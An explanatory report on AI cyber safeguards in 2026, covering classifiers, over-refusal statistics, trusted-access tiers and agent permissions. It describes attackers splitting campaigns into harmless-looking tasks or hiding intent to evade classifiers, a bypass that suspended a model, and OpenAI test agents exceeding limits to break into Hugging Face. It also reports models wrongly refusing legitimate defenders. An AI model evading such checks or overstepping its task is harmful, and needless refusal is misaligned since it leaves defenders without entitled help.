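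Final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × language model's score

The two detectors make partly different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. During training, the team averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one alarming word alone would not stop an answer.

Anthropic ran the system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it needed only 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight of their target questions.

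These are Anthropic's own results, and the rules again covered weapons of mass destruction rather than hacking. The 0.05% is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with pathogens or nerve agents. If one request in a thousand came from specialists in those fields, the system could refuse half of those requests and the figure would still be 0.05%. Hacking is harder to classify because ordinary programmers use the same vocabulary every day.

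### What the rules for hacking allow

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of Glasswing partners received, so the two products differ mostly in their safeguards. Anthropic sorts security requests to Fable 5 into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers are meant to do |
|---|---|---|
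| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power plant, hiding from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
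| Benign use | Writing secure code, installing patches, reading logs, responding to an intrusion | Allow |

Most of the hospital programmer's requests fall in the bottom two rows, and most of the penetration tester's fall in the second. Even the top row includes some defensive work. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise hiding from detection and smuggling data out, but it blocks help with both because criminals use them so often and the possible harm is so great. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, security professionals using those models could apply to have the high-risk block lifted, but not the prohibited one.

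The line between the second and third rows depends on what other models can do. Fable 5 isn't allowed to find a flaw that no other model can find, but once several public models can find it, Anthropic sees more benefit in letting Fable 5 find and fix it too. The range of blocked requests should therefore shrink as competitors catch up, if Anthropic keeps the classifiers up to date.

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin. The company made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users, because it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

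When Fable 5 blocks a request, an older Opus model can answer instead, so the user usually gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. At launch, more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). That figure includes users who never asked about security, and the switches it counts include those caused by the biology and distillation classifiers.

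### Why a small error rate blocks so many honest users

Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It therefore blocks 95 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, and lets five malicious requests through.

Attackers are so rare in this example that more than 99% of the blocked requests are legitimate, even though the classifier is right about 99% of the time. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% would still block about 500 legitimate requests. The rate would have to fall to about 0.01% before half of the blocked requests came from attackers.

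These invented figures are not enough to decide whether the classifier is worth having. Blocking 9,999 people for a minute each wastes about a week of one person's time, which is a small loss if it prevents a single serious break-in. But blocking does much more harm if some of those people are responding to a break-in, and it helps less if the 95 attackers can switch to an open-weight model.

A classifier's errors do more harm when the AI works as an agent, because every step of a task can be blocked. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of steps, a 100-step task has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of running without a block, so about 63% of such tasks are interrupted at least once. At a rate of 0.05% per step, about 5% are interrupted.

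This calculation assumes that each step carries the same independent risk of a mistake. In practice, mistakes probably cluster, since an agent that opens a suspicious file will go on discussing it for many steps. Fewer tasks would then be interrupted, but those tasks would be interrupted repeatedly and would tend to be the security tasks.

### How often do models refuse defenders?

*Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the data company Scale AI (2026), provides the fullest measurement of mistaken refusals. It uses 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so any refusal was a mistake.

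The models failed to help properly in 12.2% of the exchanges. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off ways into a machine), 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 18.9% for responding to an intrusion. The models never refused the students' requests for help reading logs. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" failed 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest.

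The models refused 21.8% of requests from students who said they were authorised, against 11.6% of requests from other students. When the researchers removed the claim from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%. They suspect that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them. If so, real testers who truthfully mention a contract are refused more often because impostors have made similar claims.

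Requests that combined a claim of authorisation with attack vocabulary were refused most often, at 50%. That figure is uncertain because the published rates imply that only about ten requests had both.

The study tested three models from 2024, and newer models may behave quite differently. Even among these three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most cautious, refused about three times as often as the open-weight Llama 3.3. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they counted vague advice and suggestions to consult a professional as refusals too. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often defenders are blocked in late 2026, but they do show which kinds of work are blocked most often.

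### Blocked in the middle of an attack

To reconstruct what OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff needed to submit many real attack commands and pieces of exploit code to an AI model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial providers blocked these requests because their safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had not named the American developer whose model it tried first.

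OpenCode, which makes a popular programming agent, had a similar experience in October. Intruders stole some of its customers' API keys, the codes that let programs use paid AI services, and attacked its systems for 48 hours straight. Its co-creator, Dax Raad, said that leading AI models helped with the investigation at first but began to refuse when it reached code that might be malicious, according to SBS News' *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"*, a Korean account of an Axios report.

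OpenCode then got access to less restricted models through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. It had applied before the attack, and the approval happened to arrive during it, according to an opinion article in Mint by Dagher and Xiao, two law students at Yale. Applying after an attack starts could easily be too late. Anthropic aims to answer applications to its own programme within seven business days.

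By Anthropic's own categories, neither Hugging Face nor OpenCode should have been blocked, because its list of benign uses includes log analysis, incident response and taking malicious software apart to see how it works. Yet Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page updated in October, warns ordinary users that the company's classifiers may interrupt malware analysis. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenCode said publicly which developer's classifier had blocked it, so another company's rules may have been at fault. Either way, these defenders were blocked when an attack had given them the most evidence to examine.

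The day-to-day effects seem milder. Users of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 told CyberScoop (*Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*) that the safeguards hinder defensive work but do not meaningfully prevent it. Eran Kinsbruner of Checkmarx, a software security company, complained that he could scan files on his own machine but not code stored on sites such as GitHub, a limit he thought made little sense for firms with thousands of online projects. The security researcher Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude about new settings for git hooks, small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. The system blocked the question as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy.

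OpenAI acknowledged in February 2026 that restrictions had hindered people working in good faith, and warned that developers and security staff might be affected while it adjusted its classifiers. Anthropic says it is working on safeguards that block fewer legitimate requests. After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI announced that it had brought the company into its trusted access programme, while Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Both companies still say that access to their strongest models must be limited because attackers would use them too.

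Critics reply that attackers can already use models without safeguards. Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, wants every defender to have powerful unrestricted models, especially open ones. His company's experience partly supports him, since an open-weight model was good enough for the job. But where an open-weight model is good enough, defenders can also avoid the blocks once they have it installed and ready. The blocks do the most harm, and the most good, in tasks that only the best private models can perform. Open-weight models trail these by only a few months, so both effects are temporary for any given task.

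### Why intent is hard to read from a request

In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), Linder, Segal and colleagues, mostly researchers at Irregular, gave three leading models two requests for identical actions. Both asked the model to collect files that might hold passwords from a company's cloud storage and then clear the records of its activity. The models refused when the request's introduction was openly malicious and complied when it was not, so an attacker in this test could have avoided refusal by hiding their intent.

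Linder and colleagues conclude that a developer should ignore what users say about their purpose and judge the technical content of their requests. They propose asking how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, how much expertise the answer would supply, how much it would help a defender, and how often legitimate users ask for such a thing. On the first question, checking a program for common flaws scores low, writing an exploit for one of them scores higher, and finding victims and running the exploit against them scores highest.

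Campbell and colleagues, by contrast, argue that models refuse legitimate work because they react to text that merely resembles harmful text. They want models to infer the user's intent from the longer conversation. They agree that a plain statement of intent proves little, but they think context can provide the missing evidence.

Linder and colleagues have the stronger argument when the user's messages are the only evidence, since a patient liar can invent a detailed context as easily as a single sentence. Their method would also have spared some of the students a refusal, because hardening a system scores low for attack and high for defence. But the hospital's tester and the thief ask for the same exploit, so a rule based on content must help both or neither. The framework also relies on experts' judgement and leaves each developer to decide how much risk to accept.

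Judging requests one at a time can also miss an attack that is split into harmless-looking tasks. Mapping a network, checking which passwords still work and sorting documents are all routine office jobs, but together they can amount to data theft. The GTG-1002 group divided its campaign this way, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says it has foiled the first-ever AI-orchestrated cyber attack* explains that this hid the purpose of the tasks from Claude. Linder and colleagues accept that even judging every request correctly would miss such a campaign. Anthropic's newer classifiers compare each answer with the conversation that led to it, which helps only if the attacker keeps the tasks in one conversation.

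### When a block fails

Testers have found ways past both refusals and classifiers. One of these, in June 2026, led to a suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them.

Closing a gap can also create more false positives. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique reported in June more than 99% of the time, but the company admits that the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic also says the technique only led Fable 5 to flaws that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find too. If that is right, honest programmers are putting up with extra interruptions for very little added security. AI developers still have a strong incentive to accept more false positives, because one publicised bypass can take a product off the market, while thousands of false positives produce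 mostly scattered complaints.

Monitoring gives the developer another chance to catch misuse that wasn't blocked during a conversation. A classifier that runs during the conversation has to be fast and use little computing power, but a developer can check stored conversations later with slower, more powerful ones, as Anthropic does to look for attempted bypasses. Investigators can also compare many requests from one account over days or weeks and recognise a campaign whose individual steps looked harmless, which is how Anthropic caught GTG-1002. The drawback is that the developer has to keep customers' conversations, and a security team's conversations may include details of flaws its employer hasn't fixed.

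Once investigators have identified an attacker, the developer can close the account. OpenAI found accounts linked to Russian-speaking criminals who were trying to build password-stealing programs and tools for controlling other people's computers, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI* (2025). Its models had refused the plainly malicious requests, and the company disrupted the operation. Closing an account also stops the attacker's harmless-looking requests, which no classifier would have caught.

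But a ban comes after the attacker has had some help, and a determined attacker can open another account. OpenAI also reported repeat offenders adapting their behaviour, some by deleting the long dashes that readers associate with ChatGPT. The thieves who broke into OpenCode stole keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, so any requests they made with those keys would have appeared to come from paying customers.

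## Who gets access with fewer blocks, and how are they checked?

OpenCode got less restricted models during an attack because it had already applied to OpenAI. By late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ran programmes that checked who a user was and then lifted some of the blocks the public faced. For approved users, these checks do much of the screening that refusals and classifiers do for everyone else.

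### Structured and differential access

Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, proposed in *Structured Access* (2022) that developers let people use a model, usually over the internet, without giving them a copy. He named this approach structured access. The developer can then limit how people use the model, and users cannot remove the limits by altering it.

Structured access favours defenders only if the developer treats them differently from other users. Under a policy of differential access, the developer arranges access so that defenders benefit more than attackers, or sooner. It might encourage everyone to use a weak tool, offer a stronger one to users it has identified and can monitor, and give the strongest only to a handful of defenders. On this view, withholding the strongest tool from those defenders too would be a mistake, because attackers may steal a model, build one or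 wait for an open-weight equivalent, and defenders would then be unprepared.

A developer choosing which defenders get access has to consider how many people depend on each one and how well each can protect the tool. Many people depend on the maker of a popular browser, and it can protect the tool well. Lives depend on a hospital's computers, but hospitals often can't protect the tool well because they may have hardly any security staff. A thief who took over a hospital's account would have the tool too. An independent researcher may have no network to defend, but she can protect millions of people by reporting the flaws she finds.

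These defenders could get different kinds of access. The browser maker could use the model directly, and the researcher could have an account that the developer monitors closely. The hospital could buy a service in which someone else runs the model and delivers the results. Anthropic and OpenAI had tried versions of all three by the end of 2026.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic first gave access to the unreleased Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, when it launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). In June it added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications.

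Anthropic chose these 150 organizations because a successful attack on any of their code could be catastrophic, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

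Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran the first version of its Cyber Verification Program, which reduced the blocks on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. For six months, a few large organisations had access to the model that was best at hacking, while a wider group had weaker models with fewer blocks.

In August Anthropic began letting business customers of Claude Security have Mythos 5 scan their code, even if it had not vetted them for direct use of the model. These customers received a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but could not ask the model to write an exploit. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from letting a user steer the model, and that the risk is much lower if the user receives only a finished product, such as a patch.

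This is a stricter form of structured access than a chat window, and it suits a company that wants its own code repaired. It reduces the risk of misuse but doesn't remove it, because an attacker could also use a list of serious flaws. Anthropic intends customers to scan only code they own, but ownership can be hard to establish because anyone can copy open-source code.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older programme into a new Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. All three include Anthropic's strongest models but differ in what the safeguards let members do with them. Glasswing's existing members moved into the top tier, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

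### What each tier allows and requires

The main terms, as Anthropic described them in early December 2026, were as follows.

| | Defence | Red Team | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
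| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence | Identity or business details, a description of the work | Identity and business details, plus proof of a professional record | Proof of authority to test such systems, a list of tasks that the Red Team tier blocks |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security measures | A second login step, API keys replaced every seven days | A login step that resists phishing, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The Red Team measures, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
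| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but running late | None |

The hospital's programmer may not need to apply, because the public models still review code, look for flaws in a user's own software and help install patches. An individual who applies for the Defence tier shows a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number.

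The penetration tester has a harder time getting access. The hospital cannot qualify on his behalf, so his firm has to apply for the Red Team tier and then get a second approval to work on clients' systems. In the form of client work Anthropic has approved for this tier, the firm's staff run the model and review its output, and the hospital sees only the finished report.

An established testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident-response teams, or recent credit for finding a publicly registered vulnerability. A smaller firm without any of these must have a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. A tester who works alone therefore cannot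 use the second route.

A company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, must document the company's security programme and the team's experience. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review every applicant for the Specialised tier. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because Anthropic thinks the Defence tier suits most infrastructure operators.

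Some activities remain forbidden to everyone, including mass destruction of data or devices, physical damage, extortion, election interference and flooding a service with traffic until it fails. Anthropic also forbids any request with a stated malicious purpose, but this rule doesn't catch attackers who hide their purpose. In the Red Team tier, classifiers still block attempts to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems as they happen, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*.

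Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their conversations so that it can look for misuse. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes this as closer surveillance in return for fewer filters. But organisations that are already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's strongest models can use the programme for internal work without the company keeping anything. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible members store the data in cloud systems they control.

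### OpenAI's route to Daybreak

OpenAI began with a looser system, a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 and later added stronger models to it. The pilot had automated identity checks for individuals and an invitation-only scheme for teams that needed more permissive models. Approved users still could not use the models to steal data, create malware or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests.

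A week after Glasswing's launch in April, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users. It had trained the model to refuse fewer legitimate security requests and to analyse programs without their source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, whereas Anthropic had admitted about 50 organisations. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the change as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

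OpenAI was more cautious with the next model. In May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). In June it began letting approved security vendors build GPT-5.5, with trusted access, into their products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

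By August OpenAI had two access tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue, which is for defensive work, removes the classifiers from a general-purpose model but keeps the model's trained refusals. Daybreak Red provides models that OpenAI has trained specifically to do security research and to refuse less. The company controls access to both tiers through identity checks, account security, monitoring, rules on permitted use and signed legal statements.

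OpenAI compared these levels of access using a set of advanced requests, such as getting past a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under its public safeguards and 2.0% under Daybreak Blue. Removing the classifiers made almost no difference because the general model refused nearly all of these requests anyway. GPT-5.6 Cyber, under Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%, up from 57.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI ran the test itself and measured how often the models complied, not whether their answers worked.

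In November OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of Red customers and promised it to the rest over the following weeks. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI's researchers used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Google had meanwhile begun offering vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards, through a programme called Fairwind.

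OpenAI tightened its access terms when it released GPT-6 Cyber. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* lists monitoring designed for security work, checks on whether the model's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do, and limits on requests that could severely harm essential services. By default, API requests must also come from OpenAI-approved networks.

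Checking a user does not guarantee that the model will stick to the user's task. In July, OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that in graded runs without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond its permitted limits 0.07% of the time, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. As with the Linux results, outsiders have not confirmed these figures.

### What happens to an attack in each tier?

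Anthropic has published a direct test of its access tiers. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on the ten challenges in CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage hacking operation. The model attempted each challenge five times under each tier's safeguards, for 50 trials per tier.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
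| Defence tier | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team tier | 0 | 34 |

With no safeguards, the model succeeded 67.6% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). This is practically the same as the Red Team result of 34 out of 50 (68%), but it must come from a different number of trials, since no whole number of successes out of 50 gives 67.6%. ETV Bharat treats the 67.6% as the result for the Specialised tier, which may be a misunderstanding, because members of that tier still face some restrictions.

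The public safeguards did very well here, although an attacker would be unlikely to submit a whole operation in one recognisable piece. The Defence result is harder to interpret. Every trial that wasn't blocked succeeded, so the model failed because of the classifiers rather than a lack of skill. "At some point" could also mean that the block came late in the operation, after the model had completed several useful stages.

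Four successes in 50 attempts is a rate of 8%. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, someone who tried 20 times would have about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92^20). The real chance could be much lower, because all four successes might have come from one easy challenge and repeated blocks on one account should attract attention. Even so, a Defence member's account could be worth stealing, although the Defence tier excludes attack work.

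In Anthropic's Red Team tier, the safeguards stopped none of the operations tested. This is reasonable, because a tier for simulated attacks would be useless if it blocked them. A few actions remain blocked, but otherwise safety in this tier depends on admitting the right people and noticing when one of them does something wrong. OpenAI's figures show a similar jump between Blue and Red, though they come from a different kind of test.

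Anthropic designed the tiers, ran the test and sells the product. The test also used only ten challenges. Even if all 50 trials were independent, 34 successes would be compatible with a true success rate of about 54% to 79%. That uncertainty barely affects the main finding, since no blocks occurred in any of the Red Team trials. The test does not show how often the Defence tier still blocks legitimate defensive work, which defenders would like to know. Anthropic warns members of all tiers to expect some mistaken blocks.

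### Can monitoring catch an approved attacker?

Monitoring is harder in the Red Team tier than among the public because an honest penetration-testing firm routinely produces the same pattern of use that exposed the GTG-1002 group. To tell the two apart, investigators would have to know which systems the firm has permission to attack, and clients grant that permission in contracts they sign after Anthropic has approved the firm.

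OpenAI checks whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation, and how much this could help depends on how precise the authorisation is. If a firm registers each client's network before a test, software can flag an attack on any other network, but nearly everything the firm does will match a general permission for penetration testing. OpenAI describes the check only briefly and doesn't specify which kind of authorisation it uses. A drawback of registering every client is that it would give an AI company a list of organisations whose weaknesses are being examined that week.

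The exception for organisations whose data Anthropic does not keep is a bigger problem. Investigators cannot review conversations that no longer exist, so the company has to rely more on vetting and on what it detects at the time. There are good reasons for the exception, since a bank may not want an outside company to store descriptions of holes in its payment system. Letting the bank store the conversations under its own control might be a reasonable compromise if investigators could still see suspicious ones quickly.

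### Do AI companies choose the winners?

Security companies have long competed on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that they now also compete on access to AI models, and that AI companies help decide who gets that access. A security testing firm with access to GPT-6 Cyber may be able to promise clients work that an equally good rival still waiting for approval cannot.

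The AI companies that decide who gets access also have a commercial interest in the cybersecurity market. Anthropic sells Claude Security, and OpenAI hired a chief revenue officer from the security software business. According to Shao, the research company Gartner expects the world to spend $51.3 billion on AI cybersecurity in 2026, nearly double the 2025 figure. A security vendor that applies for access may therefore be applying to a competitor. None of this shows that either company has rejected an applicant to protect its own sales, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it if one did.

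OpenAI replies that it wants its tools to be "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". A source told Axios that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial ones in April (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). Anthropic publishes the kinds of evidence it accepts, and outsiders can check many of them, such as accreditations. A firm that one company rejects can apply to the other, or to Google.

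These replies are fairly persuasive against the charge of favouritism, since published criteria are harder to bend than a private list of approved users. They are less helpful to an applicant that thinks Anthropic has misapplied the criteria. The applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic will decide again. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a testing firm that had built its business on the model might have little time to adjust.

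In early December Anthropic accepted vendors' applications for products that run the model in the background for defensive work, but not for products whose customers can write their own prompts. This restriction makes sense, because otherwise one approved vendor could give thousands of unvetted people access to the model. It also means that only Anthropic can sell customers direct use of the model under the programme.

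### Who waits longest?

Amazon and Microsoft had Mythos Preview in April 2026, but independent researchers could not apply for a Mythos model with reduced blocks until October. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months. That would give the early members a head start of roughly eight to fourteen months from April, and independent researchers missed the first six. They could have used OpenAI's programme or weaker Claude models in the meantime. Individuals still cannot enter Anthropic's Red Team tier.

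A good argument for this order is that when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, it protects everyone who installs the patch, including hospitals that aren't part of Glasswing, whereas a single hospital with the same model protects only itself. Large companies can also guard their accounts better. But the argument depends on patches reaching the people who need them, and this order doesn't help people who use software whose maker has gone out of business, or volunteers whose small projects weren't included.

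Lower-tier access may not be enough either. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI's own figure of 2.0% supports the complaint for advanced requests, but the complaint is weaker for reading logs or reviewing code, which Blue is designed to help with.

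When a foreign defender applies, Anthropic also considers the legal environment in which it operates and the risk that someone will divert the model to other uses or force the applicant to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, since a government could order a local company to hand over its login. But an honest company cannot change its country's laws, and Anthropic does not publish a list of countries whose laws count against an applicant.

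The US government's role in the top tier adds to the difficulty. A European power grid operator that wants the fewest blocks for testing its own equipment must accept a review involving a foreign state. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, in the United States and abroad.

Approved users also have to pay for the computing. The Vanguard USA also relays TechCrunch's report that the search for flaws in the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 for each of the 948 flaws. A large software company can easily afford that, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings could not afford to look for even a few dozen flaws at that price.

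Both developers have offered money and services in response. OpenAI backs a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. Anthropic's August announcement included $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. On 8 October, the company added free, regular scans for open-source projects and a programme that sends its engineers to help protect the computers controlling power grids, water systems and transport (Anthropic, 2026).

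An on-site engineer would probably help a water company with two computer staff more than a login to Mythos would. It is less clear that free scans help volunteers, because several told Anthropic that they could not keep up with the reports they already had. Scans are more useful when they come with good patches, and Anthropic says it will propose patches too. The AI developer still decides which projects to help and how, so a researcher who wants to investigate her own suspicion about a program needs her own access to the model.

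### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

More misuse gets past vetting as a programme grows. Suppose one approved user in a thousand misuses the model in a given year, or loses control of an account to someone who does. A programme with 200 users would have one such case every five years on average. With 5,000 users there would be five a year, and with 200,000 there would be 200 a year.

The rate is invented, but the sizes are plausible. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The companies can answer the complaint about fairness by admitting more people, but each new member increases the risk of theft and misuse. Only better checks or monitoring would reduce both problems at once.

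Much of the security in these programmes is designed to make a stolen account less useful. A phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware key, works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page cannot capture it. OpenAI has required hardware keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins in its upper two tiers, and in the Defence tier from 15 December 2026.

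API keys are a particular weakness, because a program that holds one needs no further proof of identity. The thieves who robbed OpenCode's customers were after these keys. If a key expires after seven days, a thief can use it for a week at most, and OpenAI's restriction to approved networks should make a stolen key useless from elsewhere. Anthropic's published rules are confusing, because they require Red Team members to replace their keys every seven days in one passage and to switch keys off altogether in another.

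For many of the other measures, the applicant's word seems to be the main evidence. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they run background checks, restrict outgoing network traffic and use only company devices. Its software enforces some of the rules. For example, it counts users and suspends access throughout an organisation that exceeds its limit. But the software cannot verify that an organisation has checked a new employee's background.

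Admission to a programme is thus poor evidence that a company is secure. An in-house red team may support its application with a certificate from an outside audit, but an audit only covers the company's procedures at the time of the auditor's visit, and a testing firm can qualify without an audit. A client who hires a firm because Anthropic has approved it may be reading too much into the approval. Random inspections of members and a duty to report any break-in quickly would give better evidence, but a large company could absorb the added costs more easily than a firm with two testers.

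None of these measures stops an approved employee who decides to sell exploits. The user limits reduce the number of people who could, and background checks may deter a few. Banks have the same problem with staff who can move money, so they often require a second person to approve a large transfer. An AI developer could likewise require a user's colleague to approve before the model runs an exploit against a live system. Honest testers would probably mind that less than a refusal.

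### Access during an attack

An organisation that has never applied may not realise it needs a less restricted model until intruders are already in its network. The Defence tier's two-day target is much shorter than the seven business days Anthropic was promising in October, but it is still a long time in an attack like OpenCode's, which lasted 48 hours. Anthropic's published targets include no faster route for an organisation under attack.

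Under one proposal, the developer would, within about an hour, give a victim of a cyberattack temporary access to a model with fewer blocks, and complete the usual checks afterwards. If this route had existed in July, Hugging Face might have used it instead of switching to an open-weight model.

The danger is that attackers will claim to be victims, just as they already claim to be penetration testers. An emergency desk would be under pressure to decide quickly with little evidence. An intruder might even control the victim's email and answer the developer's questions convincingly.

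A developer could limit the damage by offering only what a victim needs. Reading logs, taking malware apart and tracing an intruder's steps fall within the Defence tier, so emergency access need not include writing exploits. The access could expire after a few days, and staff could review every conversation. The developer could also require confirmation from an organisation it already trusts, such as a national cybersecurity agency or an approved incident-response firm, using a telephone number it had on file before the attack.

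Preparation would make much of this unnecessary. A hospital could prove its identity in advance, leave the access switched off, and activate it in an emergency with a hardware key kept in a safe. It could also retain a response firm that already has approval, or keep an open-weight model installed on a separate machine. Organisations with no security staff are the least likely to do any of these things, and they would be the main users of an emergency desk.

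## What should an AI agent be able to reach while it works?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had given a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, although no employee had told them to attack anyone outside the test. Vetting users could not have prevented this, because the user was OpenAI itself. To prevent accidents like this, whoever runs an agent has to limit what it can reach while it works.

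### Least privilege

Security engineers already limit ordinary programs in this way. Under the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, each program and each user gets only the permissions that the job requires. A program that prints a hospital's appointment letters has to read names and addresses, but it doesn't need to read diagnoses or delete records. Least privilege limits the damage if the program goes wrong or somebody takes control of it, but it doesn't make the program less likely to go wrong.

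The principle is harder to apply to an agent. A letter-printing program does the same thing every day, so an engineer can easily list the permissions it needs. An agent chooses its own steps, and its operator can't foresee them all. Giving it every permission its user has is the easiest solution but a dangerous one, because an agent that gets stuck may try anything those permissions allow.

### One repair in one repository

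Suppose the hospital's programmer asks an agent to fix the booking program, which accepts surnames of any length. The code is in a repository, which stores a program's files and the history of their changes. If the agent runs under the programmer's account, as often happens, it can reach far more than the repair requires.

| | What the repair needs | What the agent often gets | What the surplus would allow |
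|---|---|---|---|
| Files | A copy of the booking program's code | Everything on the programmer's laptop | Reading patients' details in an old backup |
| Sites | A short list of approved software packages | The whole internet | Sending the hospital's files to a stranger, or attacking another company |
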